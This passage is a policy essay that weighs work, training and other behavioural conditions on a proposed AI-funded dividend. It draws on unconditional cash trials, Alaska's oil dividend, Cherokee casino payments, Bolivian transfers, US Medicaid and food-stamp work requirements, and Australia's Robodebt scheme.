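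An earlier, non-randomized comparison suggests that a threat can change behavior before people learn how seriously to take it. *Enforcing Compulsory Schooling through Credible Coercion* (Justman and Peyton, 2018) found that many more Indigenous children in the Territory sat the national literacy and numeracy tests in the year after the measure began. But officials rarely carried out the threat, and the gain did not last.

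Officials elsewhere have hesitated for the same reason. In a review of the evidence, Justman and Peyton (2014) cite research finding that cutting welfare payments for truancy did not significantly improve attendance unless caseworkers also helped the family. Caseworkers often discovered a valid reason for the absences, and administrators disliked taking money from the children they were trying to help. A condition on a dividend would face this problem whenever the people who fail it are obviously in need. Enforcing the condition would do visible harm, but people would stop taking it seriously if officials didn't enforce it.

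### What people do with cash that has no conditions

The best recent evidence on how unconditional money affects work comes from a trial organised by the non-profit OpenResearch. For three years, 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in two American states received $1,000 a month, and another 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database of evaluations, 58 percent of participants had a job when the trial began and 57 percent were parents.

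The larger payment moderately reduced work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reports that the payment lowered labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, and their households earned 29 cents less for every extra dollar they received.

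Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, looking for work or self-improvement. Recipients who lost a job took a little longer to find another but did not find better ones. The payments had no clear effect on completed degrees, although younger recipients may have enrolled in more education. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

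Recipients spent most of the money on everyday consumption. According to Mureithi, more than half of the additional spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents also spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

Advocates of a work condition can fairly cite these results, since they show people using unconditional cash to work less. But both groups received unconditional cash, one a large amount and the other a small amount. The trial therefore estimates how many people would work under an unconditional dividend (*u*), but not how many more would work if the payment required them to.

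The result helps indicate how much a work condition would have to achieve. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people on low incomes would work while receiving $12,000 a year unconditionally, and that a work condition would raise this to 780, about twice the increase needed to reverse the fall that Vivalt and colleagues found. With the earlier 5 percent rate of wrongful refusals, 259 people would go unpaid. If each loss costs society $5,300, as in the earlier example of a $12,000 dividend, and checking costs $30 a person, the condition breaks even only if each additional worker is worth about $17,500 a year to society, beyond what the job is worth to the worker. That is far more than a low-paid worker pays in tax.

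Other trials of unconditional cash have found smaller effects on work, or none. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomized pilots with published results on employment, the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that cash encourages work, because only four of the 30 paid at least 500 people and small trials can easily mislead in either direction.

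Vivalt and colleagues describe Baby's First Years, a trial that gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20 a month on a card labelled "4MyBaby". Researchers found no effect on the mothers' employment.

In Germany, people who received €1,200 a month for three years were no less likely to have a job than the control group. Kasy, who helped to run the trial, and Lehner report in a brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that a few recipients moved to part-time work. Public revenue fell by about €90 a month per person, or 7.5 percent of the payment. Recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved, and part of the gain lasted after the payments stopped. Kasy and Lehner think these gains were larger than in most North American trials because the payments were generous and predictable. But the American recipients of $1,000 a month were also guaranteed three years of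 payments, and their gains faded.

All of these payments had an end date. People who know their money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent dividend of the same size could reduce work more.

### When there are too few jobs

To the extent that the work requirements of the 1990s succeeded, they did so because employers were hiring. If AI leaves 1,000 people competing for 600 jobs, at least 400 will be out of work whatever the rules are. Requiring a job would then deny them the dividend for something they cannot change. If they only had to apply for jobs, they could keep the money, but they would be sending applications that employers have no use for.

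When jobs are scarce, randomized trials can also overstate how much a work requirement raises employment. Suppose two groups of 100 people live in the same town, and 50 in each would normally have a job. A requirement makes the first group search harder, and five of its members take jobs that members of the second would have got, so 55 people work in the first group and 45 in the second. Researchers would measure an effect of 10 percentage points, although total employment in the town would not have changed. A national requirement would apply to everyone, so this kind of gain would disappear.

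An Austrian pilot programme guaranteed work to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, a town near Vienna. According to Kasy and Lehner, almost everyone offered a job accepted it, which suggests that a lack of suitable jobs had kept them out of work more than a lack of willingness. Each eligible person gained about 555 days of employment over the programme. Long-term unemployment nearly vanished, and short-term unemployment did not rise, as it might have if the new jobs had displaced existing ones. After savings on benefits and extra tax revenue, the programme cost the public about €220 per participant per month.

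The pilot covered a single town, and its town-wide results were compared with those of similar towns that had no programme. Nobody had to accept a job, so the pilot is evidence for offering jobs and not for withholding money. But it still weakens the case for a work condition. If nearly everyone takes a decent job when one exists, the state needs to pay for the jobs, and punishing people for not having one adds little.

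Service conditions like Dyson's have even less evidence behind them than training conditions. None of these trials required people to spend a year or two in public service in return for a payment. The closest was the Dutch research on volunteering, which tested the effect of removing a duty to look for work. A trial of a service condition would need the same three groups as Zomba's and a measure of what the service is worth to the people who receive it, since work that nobody needs would add nothing to *V*.

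## Dividends already paid from oil, gas and casino income

Alaska has shared income from oil, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians (EBCI) from a casino, and Bolivia from natural gas, each for 20 years or more and with no planned end. Their payments therefore provide better evidence than a three-year trial about how people behave when a dividend is permanent and what politicians do to it. But none of them randomly assigned behavioural conditions, so the evidence cannot show how much a condition adds to the effect of a payment.

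### How Alaska pays its residents

In the 1970s, Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from North Slope oil, and voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests part of the state's oil royalties, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the returns. New oil revenue fell from 12.2 percent of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6 percent in 2016 (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). The returns now depend far more on financial markets than on each year's oil production.

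Anyone who has lived in Alaska for at least 12 months can apply, including permanent residents and refugees who are not citizens. Each child receives a separate payment. The main exclusion based on conduct is for people who were in prison for a felony during the previous year. Unlike a work or training condition, this rule penalises an act rather than requiring one. It is also much easier to check, because the state already knows whom it has imprisoned.

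### Employment and part-time work in Alaska

Almost everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu needed a comparison group from outside the state. They combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, weighted to resemble Alaska in 1977–1981 in employment, age, education and industry. From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with a job averaged only 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in this "synthetic" Alaska. The share working part-time, for which they used a different mix of states, was 1.8 percentage points (17 percent) higher.

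To test whether chance could explain these gaps, they repeated the calculation 1,836 times as if the dividend had begun in other states or years. About 94 percent of these repetitions produced a larger gap in employment than the real one, but only 2 percent produced a larger gap in part-time work. Married women accounted for much of the rise in part-time work. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time jobs, while others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

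The 95 percent range for the change in employment runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Jones and Marinescu calculate that the income effect alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points, well inside that range. On this evidence, a large fall in employment is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

Jones and Marinescu's preferred explanation is that local spending of the dividend creates jobs, which offset the income effect. Their estimates suggest that people worked less in industries that sell mainly outside the state, but show almost no change in industries with local customers. They also cite a study by Feinberg and Kuehn, who compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger payments reduced hours of work. That method misses any jobs the dividend creates, because those jobs benefit families with large and small payments alike.

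A national AI dividend might create fewer jobs this way. Alaska's fund brings investment income from elsewhere into a small economy, while a tax on American AI companies would partly move spending from their American shareholders to other Americans.

Alaska's payment is also modest. It has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a person, close to what Sanders expects his fund to pay at first. An average family received about $3,900 a year in the period studied. Alaska therefore provides good evidence about a dividend of that size, but weak evidence about one of $12,000 a person.

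### Who sets the amount

For more than three decades, a formula set Alaska's total dividend payout at about a tenth of the fund's returns over the previous five years, divided among the applicants. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payout. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not guarantee payment and that legislators had to appropriate the dividend each year like other spending. Politicians now set the amount, often near the end of budget negotiations, according to Fortune (2025).

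| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 in energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 in energy relief |

Proposals for Alaska's 2026 dividend varied widely. Governor Mike Dunleavy's budget included about $3,650 a person. According to the Juneau Independent, an early legislative draft set the dividend at zero as a placeholder, and a committee later voted 6 to 5 for the full formula amount even though its leaders considered it implausible. Legislators settled on $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, which KSTK (2026) attributes to higher oil revenue during the war between the United States and Iran. Nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy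 Relief* (2026).

The dividend competes with other state spending. The fund is worth $91.9 billion. It sent the state $3.8 billion in its last financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Dunleavy's proposal would have cost $2.37 billion, more than 60 percent of a transfer that size. The $1,000 dividend costs about $600 million, or 16 percent. In 2024 the dividend's share was 25 percent, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024).

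Walker, running for governor again, proposed in June 2026 to end the programme with a final payment of $10,000 a person, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. That would cost about $6 billion. A person earning 5 percent on investments would need $20,000 to replace a permanent income of $1,000 a year.

Even a long-established dividend can lose half its value in one budget. Alaska needs the same money for public services, and a behavioural condition on the dividend would not have solved that problem.

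### Casino payments to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in western North Carolina in the mid-1990s and has since divided half the profits equally among its members twice a year. In the early years, each person's share averaged about $6,000 a year. Adults receive the money whether or not they work and wherever they live. The tribe puts each child's share into a trust fund.

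The Great Smoky Mountains Study was already following 1,420 local children, about 350 of them American Indian, whom it had recruited in 1993 at ages 9, 11 and 13. When the payments began, the youngest Cherokee children had about six years left before they turned 18, and the oldest had about two. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) compares the younger Cherokee children with the oldest, and uses non-Indian children of the same ages to account for other changes in the area.

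Four more years of payments to the household raised the probability of finishing high school by age 19 by almost 15 percent. Among children from families that had been poor before the casino opened, the extra payments added about one year of education by age 21. Children from other families showed no clear gain. The payments also raised school attendance by about two and a half days a quarter, and by almost four days for children from the formerly poor families.

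Young people whose families received the payments were 22 percent less likely to be arrested at ages 16 and 17, but no less likely at later ages. Parents did not work less, according to the same study. They supervised their children more closely, and fathers were about half as likely to be arrested as similar fathers without payments.

The children's mental health improved too. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programmes, describes research by Jane Costello and colleagues which found that psychiatric symptoms fell among children whose families the casino income had lifted out of poverty, but stayed high among those whose families remained poor. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* reports that the first group's average symptom score fell from 4.28 to 2.90, the level of children who had never been poor.

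Some of the differences lasted. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, interviewed 1,266 participants again at ages 25 or 30. After adjustment for differences that existed before the casino, participants whose families had received payments reported about a third as many anxiety symptoms and half as many depression symptoms as the others. They also had better physical health and finances and took fewer risks, but the groups did not differ clearly in alcohol problems or social relationships.

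### The diploma rule

Cherokee teenagers could collect the money in their trust fund at 18 if they had finished high school, but otherwise had to wait until 21. Akee and colleagues therefore compare the rise in graduation to the result of a conditional transfer, even though the parents' payments had no behavioural condition.

The comparison between age groups cannot separate the effect of extra household income from that of the diploma rule, because nobody in the study had one without the other and both influences were stronger for younger children. If a child's share was also about $6,000 a year, the oldest children had about $12,000 in trust at 18 and the youngest about $36,000, before tax and investment returns. The youngest therefore had three times as much to gain by graduating on time, and they had also spent more years in a household with extra income.

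Prior poverty does not settle the question either. Extra income might matter most to poor children because it relieves hardship, but a diploma rule might too, because richer children are more likely to graduate anyway.

The effect of the money itself is clearer in other results, since a rule about teenagers' diplomas cannot easily explain why fathers were arrested less often or why younger children had fewer psychiatric symptoms. But the casino also brought other changes. The tribe spent the other half of the profits on services and buildings, though Akee and colleagues report that the large projects began only in 2001–2002, too late to affect these children before they turned 18.

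Copeland and colleagues argue that payments received in adulthood cannot explain the lasting benefits, because all the Cherokee participants received them alike. They overlook the larger trust funds that the youngest would have collected. The benefits were also greater for children with two American Indian parents at home, whose households received twice the casino income but who did not necessarily have larger trust funds of their own. This suggests that the household's money explains the benefits, although having two parents at home may itself have helped.

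### A delay in place of a refusal

The diploma rule is milder than the conditions in most of the trials, because a young person who misses the deadline still gets the money later. The loss when someone goes unpaid (*L* in the break-even rule) is therefore only the harm of waiting, which can still be serious for people who need the money at once. When the Tribal Council debated splitting up the payment, Councilmember Teresa McCoy worried about teenagers who already had children to support, according to the Smoky Mountain News article *Staggered payments for Cherokee Minors' Fund*.

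By then the trust fund was paying graduates a lump sum of about $130,000 after tax. The tribe's vice chief complained that many bought an expensive car, did not insure it, wrecked it and had nothing left. The council split the payment into instalments at 18, 21 and 25, partly for this reason and partly to reduce federal tax. In December 2024 the council switched to five instalments between 18 and 25, as McKie (2024) reported in *Dinilawigi (Tribal Council) changes Minors Fund Distribution plan*.

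The rules changed again in April 2026. Members can now request money every year from age 18, but at 18 or 19 they must have a high-school diploma or equivalent and complete an online personal finance course (EBCI, 2026). Members with disabilities can use a certificate of attendance instead of a diploma. A graduate can take up to $60,000 at 18, and someone who does not meet the conditions must wait until 20.

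The Ho-Chunk Nation's rule was much stricter. Its law, quoted in *Decorah v. Ho-Chunk Nation Office of Tribal Enrollment*, made members without a diploma wait until 25 and did not accept the equivalency certificates that the Cherokee accept. A government could use such a delay for an AI dividend held in trust for children, but it would be harder to use for adults who need the payment to live on.

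### Payments across many tribes

The Cherokee results come from one tribe and a few hundred children. *Tribal Casinos, Economic Wellbeing, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Akee, Jones and Simeonova) uses tax records for about 102,000 American Indian adults who had lived on or near reservations in 1989. Some tribes opened a casino without paying cash to members, and others began payments about a year and a half after opening, so the researchers could estimate the effects of the casino and the cash separately.

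The cash raised adults' incomes by 7 to 8 percent and lowered the share with formal employment by 1.8 percentage points. This contrasts with the finding that Cherokee parents did not work less. The payments range from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, and tribes keep the amounts secret, so the average effect is a poor guide to what a dividend of any particular size would do. Tribes also chose whether to pay members, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

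### Bolivia's school grant and pension

Bolivia uses income from natural gas and state companies to help fund two payments, only one of which depends on what recipients do. The Bono Juancito Pinto, which began in 2006, pays 200 bolivianos a year (about $29 at the official exchange rate of the 2010s) to public-school pupils who attend regularly. It started with the first five grades and covered all of primary and secondary school by 2014. The Renta Dignidad, which began in 2008, is a monthly pension for Bolivians aged 60 and over, whatever their work history. People with another pension receive less.

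The table gives approximate figures for the mid-2010s. The pension figures come from a 2016 International Labour Organization brief, and the cost of the school grant is the number of pupils multiplied by the payment.

| | School grant | Pension |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 2.2 million pupils | About 91 percent of people over 60 |
| Amount per person | $29 a year | $29 to $36 a month |
| Yearly cost | About $64 million, or 0.2 percent of GDP | About 1 percent of GDP |
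| Behavioural condition | Regular attendance | None |

The school grant reaches more people, but the pension costs about five times as much and makes a much larger difference to each recipient. The International Labour Organization credits the pension with reducing poverty among recipient households by 14 percent. Sebastián Martínez studied an earlier pension, the Bonosol, by comparing households with members just above and just below the qualifying age. He found that food consumption in poor rural households rose by more than the payment itself, apparently because they invested some of the money in farming.

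The evidence on the school grant is weaker. Dropout fell after the grant began, but Bolivia's economy was also growing quickly. Most children of primary-school age already attended school, so the condition could change few decisions about their schooling, and $29 a year is little compared with what a teenager could earn. The grant reached different grades at different times, so researchers can compare children who qualified with those who did not yet qualify. But that comparison measures the combined effect of the money and the condition, as Progresa's did. Comparing the grant with the pension would not isolate the condition's effect either, because the pension goes to old people rather than schoolchildren.

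The Bonosol also shows the risk of financing an AI dividend from company shares. In 1997, Bolivia paid people over 65 about $248 each, relying on shares it had kept when it partly privatised its state companies. The companies' dividends did not cover the cost. The next government replaced the payment with one of about $60, and a later government restored the original programme. Under the Sanders bill, recipients would bear the risk of low dividends instead of the government.

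### Using rule changes to measure a condition

These programmes provide evidence that short trials cannot. On average, the permanent payments in Alaska and on reservations have not led more people to stop working than OpenResearch's temporary $1,000 a month did, though most of the permanent payments were probably smaller. The Cherokee payments made up a quarter to a third of many households' income, and families could plan around them throughout a child's upbringing.

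People may also respond differently to conditions on money they regard as their own. A Cherokee teenager has an individual account, and the diploma rule affects only when the money is paid. A parent in a two-year trial receives a grant from outsiders who can end it, and may be more willing to accept conditions.

The changes to the Cherokee rules could be used to estimate the diploma rule's own effect on graduation. A graduate could once collect the whole trust fund at 18, then a third of it, then at most a fifth, and now up to $60,000. Payments to adults continued throughout, so the estimate would separate the incentive to graduate from the effect of household income. If the rule strongly affects graduation, on-time graduation should have fallen when the amount available at 18 shrank and should rise now that it has grown. The estimate would be rough because the tribe is small and the pandemic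 disrupted schooling during the same period.

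## Checking compliance, and the people wrongly refused

A Cherokee teenager has to prove only once that she finished high school, using a document her school issues anyway. Most of the conditions proposed for an AI dividend would require new proof every few months. The closest large example is the work requirement that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 added to Medicaid. Medicaid pays for health care rather than giving people cash, but officials would have to follow the same steps to enforce a work condition on a dividend.

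The rule applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through their state's expansion of Medicaid to more people on low incomes. According to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, they must spend 80 hours a month working, doing community service or taking part in a work programme, study at least half-time, combine these activities, or earn a minimum income. Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday* gives that minimum as $580 a month, which equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. The rule starts nationally on January 1, 2027, but Nebraska began in May 2026.

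### How officials apply an 80-hour rule

Officials first need a definition of each activity. Months after the law passed, Manatt's *CMS Issues Initial Guidance on Work Reporting Requirements, Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* still listed as open questions what counts as community service and how to calculate part-time education. The income test avoids such questions, but it measures earnings rather than hours. Someone who earns $29 an hour passes with 20 hours of work a month, while someone who volunteers for 70 hours fails.

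The next step is to collect proof. When Arkansas introduced an earlier work requirement in 2018, it at first accepted reports only through a website that closed every night. A state can make this step much easier by accepting people's own declarations. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) found that 29 of 43 states planned to do so, and argued that CMS was unlawfully restricting the practice. Self-declaration leads to few wrongful refusals, but it also lets people claim hours they never worked.

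States can also look for proof in records they already hold. Nebraska's Medicaid director said that income and health data could settle 74 percent of cases automatically, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. The work rule covers about 70,000 people in the state, so roughly 18,000 would have to supply proof themselves. Many of them probably do work that leaves poor records, such as casual work, self-employment or volunteering.

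Exemptions require a judgement about each person's circumstances. Nebraska searches medical claims for diagnoses that make someone "medically frail", but KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* notes that claims arrive some time after treatment. A person who has just fallen ill can therefore look healthy in the data. Doctors could fill the gap, but the American College of Physicians says they are not trained to judge whether someone can meet a work rule, as Axios' *Medicaid's work requirement crunch arrives* (2026) reports. The federal list of exemptions also omits homeless people, although conservatives had often said that vulnerable people would be exempt, according to Houghton (2026) in *Medicaid Work Rule Leaves Homeless People in the Cold*.

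Exempting people in areas with few jobs would matter a great deal if AI destroyed jobs. Nebraska DHHS's *Work Requirements* explains that the state automatically excuses people in counties with an emergency declaration or high unemployment (a threshold of 8 percent or 1.5 times the national rate). Fourteen counties were on its list. A dividend with a work condition could likewise suspend it wherever jobs are scarce, without asking anyone for paperwork. However, the official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so it could stay low in a place where AI had eliminated many jobs.

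The Washington Times (2026) reports that if a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must send a warning and allow 30 days for a reply. The warning fails if the letter goes to an old address or the recipient does not understand it. Advocates in Nebraska told NPR (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026) that people did not know whether the rules applied to them and that some had received wrong information. The governor had said the state would not add staff for the new rules, and he later froze hiring across the government.

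In an NPR report, Eli McCreary of Omaha, who was 64 and had just learned he had kidney cancer, said a hospital told him he no longer had Medicaid. A call-centre worker told him he had not met the work requirement. McCreary, who also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, cancelled a scan and missed a cancer-related appointment, which set him back a month. An appeal could restore his insurance but not the lost month. If someone were refused a dividend, back pay would repair more of the harm, but it would not restore a home lost while waiting.

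### Nebraska's first results

Through August 2026, Nebraska rejected 557 applications and ended coverage for 533 existing members because of the Medicaid work requirement, according to Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. The state calls the launch very successful. It told NPR that 86 percent of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93 percent of existing members kept their coverage.

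Even if the other 7 percent all lost coverage because of the rule, at the same rate about 4,900 of all 70,000 people would lose it in each round of checks. Michigan Public (2026) cites a forecast of 30,000 losses for the state. The early figures suggest this forecast is too high, but members will face checks twice a year, and the total would also include rejected applicants. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", a category that may include more paperwork problems.

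Of the Medicaid members who lost coverage at renewal, 92 percent had not supplied the information the state requested. Most people who met the activity requirement did so through their income. Of those who kept coverage, 61 percent were exempt, mainly because they were parents or medically frail. In *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, Galewitz (2026) blames red tape for the losses.

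This is plausible, but a missing form does not prove that someone was working. A person who knows she has not met the requirement has little reason to reply. Paperwork failures were also common before the rule, accounting for 53 percent of the people Nebraska removed from Medicaid in September 2025, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*. To count wrongful refusals (of people who complied or were exempt), the state would have to investigate a sample of those it dropped. *Implementing Community Engagement Requirements in Medicaid* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommended a public plan for monitoring and evaluating the requirements.

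On November 13, CMS allowed states to postpone refusals until the end of June 2027 while they test their systems. States have until December 11 to choose. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that about a dozen have said they will take the extra time, while Iowa declined it and planned to start on December 1. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to repeal the changes, but President Trump could veto a repeal. Before it offered states the delay, CMS expected 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected that between 4.9 and 10.1 million people would lose it in 2028.

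### Work requirements and employment

Arkansas required adults aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid to work 20 hours a week, do another approved activity or qualify for an exemption. About 18,000 people lost coverage between June 2018 and April 2019, when a federal judge stopped the programme. For *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, Sommers, Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,706 low-income adults there and in three other states in late 2019, and compared the answers with surveys from 2016 and 2018. They found no evidence that employment had risen, either during the programme or later. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) reached a similar result with national survey data. It found that the rule raised the uninsured share of the targeted age group by 4.4 percentage points, while employment fell by 0.7 points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

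An earlier survey by the Sommers team helps explain why. The researchers compared people in the targeted age group with younger and older Arkansans, and with people in other states. They estimated that more than 95 percent of those subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. In the break-even rule, this means *u* was so high that the condition could influence almost nobody. Far more than 5 percent of those subject to the rule lost coverage, so most of the losses were probably wrongful refusals.

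*Comments from Richard Besser, MD, on Medicaid Work Requirements Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that people who lost coverage in Arkansas had more than $2,200 in medical debt on average, and that some took their medicine less regularly or delayed care. The Paragon Health Institute, which supports work requirements, studied the same state and found no significant change in measures of health. Both findings can be true, since ten months is a short time for a change in insurance to affect health.

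The strongest study of food stamps also found large losses of benefits and no gain in employment. Adults under 50 who had no disability or dependants could receive food stamps for only three months in three years unless they worked or trained for 20 hours a week. In *Employed in a SNAP?* (2023), Colin Gray, Adam Leive and colleagues studied Virginia after it brought this rule back in 2013. They compared people just under 50 with people just over 50, who were exempt but should otherwise be almost identical. The requirement made existing recipients 23 percentage points more likely to leave the programme and cut participation among those subject to it by 53 percent. Homeless people were especially likely to lose their benefits. These findings apply best to people close to 50, and younger adults might respond differently.

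The 2025 law extended the food-stamp work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. ABC News reports that participation fell from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a faster decline than forecasters expected. In Arizona, participation fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new requirements. The law changed other parts of the programme at the same time, so the national figure does not show how much of the decline the work requirement caused.

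### The government's case

The Trump administration argues that the Medicaid requirement will raise employment and reduce poverty. *Medicaid Work Requirements Should Incentivize Employment, Reduce Poverty*, by ASPE, the research office of the Department of Health and Human Services, compared nine ways of encouraging work. It found that the work requirements of the 1990s, combined with other support, produced one of the largest long-term increases in employment. ASPE estimates that the Medicaid rule could lift 1.6 to 2.9 million people out of poverty. NOTUS's *Scientists Say HHS Is Spinning Their Data to Push Medicaid Work Requirements* reports an expected employment gain of more than 4 percentage points over five years. It also reports that researchers whose work ASPE cites accuse the office of misrepresenting their findings.

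A gain of about 4 points would not produce such a large fall in poverty. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, found that the poverty estimate assumes a 57 percent rise in the number of recipients working, 13 times the effect of the welfare-to-work programmes. Under that assumption, families would earn an extra $16,780 on average. ASPE also leaves out the results from Arkansas.

The results of the 1990s programmes give the employment claim better support, but those programmes spent thousands of dollars per person helping people find work. CMS (2026) announced $200 million in federal grants for state computer systems and administration under the Medicaid rule. Nearly 20 million people had this kind of Medicaid in 2025, so the grants come to about $10 per person. CMS encourages states to put people in touch with employers and training providers, but a referral is much less help than the earlier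 programmes gave.

Supporters also expect the requirement to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). If employment rises little, most of the saving has to come from insuring fewer people. A government that wanted to save money on a dividend could pay everyone a little less without having to check whether anyone met a requirement.

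### What checking costs

Mexico's Progresa is evidence that checking compliance can cost little relative to the money a programme hands out. Evaluators at the International Food Policy Research Institute estimated that about 9 of every 100 pesos in the programme's budget went to administration, including a little over 2 pesos for the conditions. Teachers and nurses who already worked for the state recorded school attendance and clinic visits.

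Georgia's experience was much worse. Since July 2023, poor adults there have had to show 80 hours of activity a month to join Pathways to Coverage, the state's limited expansion of Medicaid. Georgia expected about 25,000 members in the first year and enrolled roughly 4,300. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported about $54 million in administrative costs and $26 million in medical costs. Much of the administrative money went on building computer systems, so administration's share of spending should fall if more people join. The low enrolment is a separate problem, and counts of refusals don't fully capture it because they leave out eligible people who give up before applying.

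Nebraska's health department put the cost of contractors for the work requirement and other Medicaid changes at $8.2 million over two years, NPR reports. That is about $59 a year for each of the 70,000 people covered by the work requirement, about twice the $30 in the earlier break-even example. At that rate, checking 200 million adults for a national dividend would cost about $12 billion a year. A national agency could spread the cost of its software over more people, so the figure might be lower. Even at $30 a person, checking would use up 3 percent of a $1,000 dividend, compared with 0.25 percent of a $12,000 one.

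### The trouble with a participation income

Atkinson's participation income would pay people for study, volunteering and care as well as for work. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, argue that such a payment cannot be inclusive, cheap to run and seriously enforced all at once. If officials check very little, almost everyone gets the money, and the scheme is close to an unconditional basic income. If they accept only activities that are easy to verify, the scheme becomes an ordinary work requirement. If they accept many activities and verify each one strictly, the cost to the state and the burden on recipients become very large.

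The difficulty begins with writing the rule. A law could require ten hours a week of employment, university study, volunteering for a charity, or care for a parent, child or spouse. This is clear, but it excludes people who care for a neighbour, and people could set up charities just to qualify. A law could instead pay anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity", which would include those carers but let each official decide what society values. Or it could list in detail the approved courses, organisations and types of care, but the list would be so long that neither recipients nor officials would know it well, and overworked officials would fall back on rules of thumb.

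Payrolls show who has a job and university records show who has enrolled, but no reliable source shows who provides care at home or for how many hours. Officials would have to inspect private homes or believe what people told them.

A government could avoid counting hours by using facts it already knows. Medicaid does this when it exempts parents and people with certain diagnoses. A participation income could pay everyone who has a young child or lives with a disabled relative. This would be cheap to administer and include many carers, but it would also pay a parent who leaves all the care to someone else. The government would in effect have replaced the behavioural condition with an eligibility rule.

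De Wispelaere and Stirton think the administrative problem also undermines the political case. Supporters of a basic income and supporters of work requirements can agree on Atkinson's compromise while the details are vague, but they want opposite things once officials have to choose between loose and strict enforcement.

### Robodebt and automated checking

AI could make many checks much cheaper. Software can read payslips, compare them with tax records and answer questions at any hour. CMS already urges states to use automated checks before asking people for documents. Its Medicaid director, Dan Brillman, said that someone whose work appears in the data "should not have to track down paperwork to prove it". Such automation would prevent many wrongful refusals among people with regular jobs.

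AI would help much less with the cases that cause most of the difficulty. If nobody has recorded how long a woman spends looking after her father, better software has no data to check her claim against. An AI system could create a record from her phone's location, but this would show only that she was in her father's house, not whether she was caring for him. More surveillance would give a fuller picture but intrude much further on privacy. AI also makes it easier to invent convincing timesheets and care diaries, so officials might come to trust documents less. Even with complete records, someone would still have to decide whether an online course in astrology counts as study, and defend that decision.

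Automation also lets one mistake affect everyone at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It enforced a means test, not a behavioural condition, and used simple arithmetic, not AI, but a work condition would rely on the same kind of data matching. The tax office had each person's annual income, while benefits depended on fortnightly income. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

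Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no income. Robodebt's software would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed income while claiming benefits. Officials had previously used such mismatches as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt the government could base a debt on the calculation alone. It then expected her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

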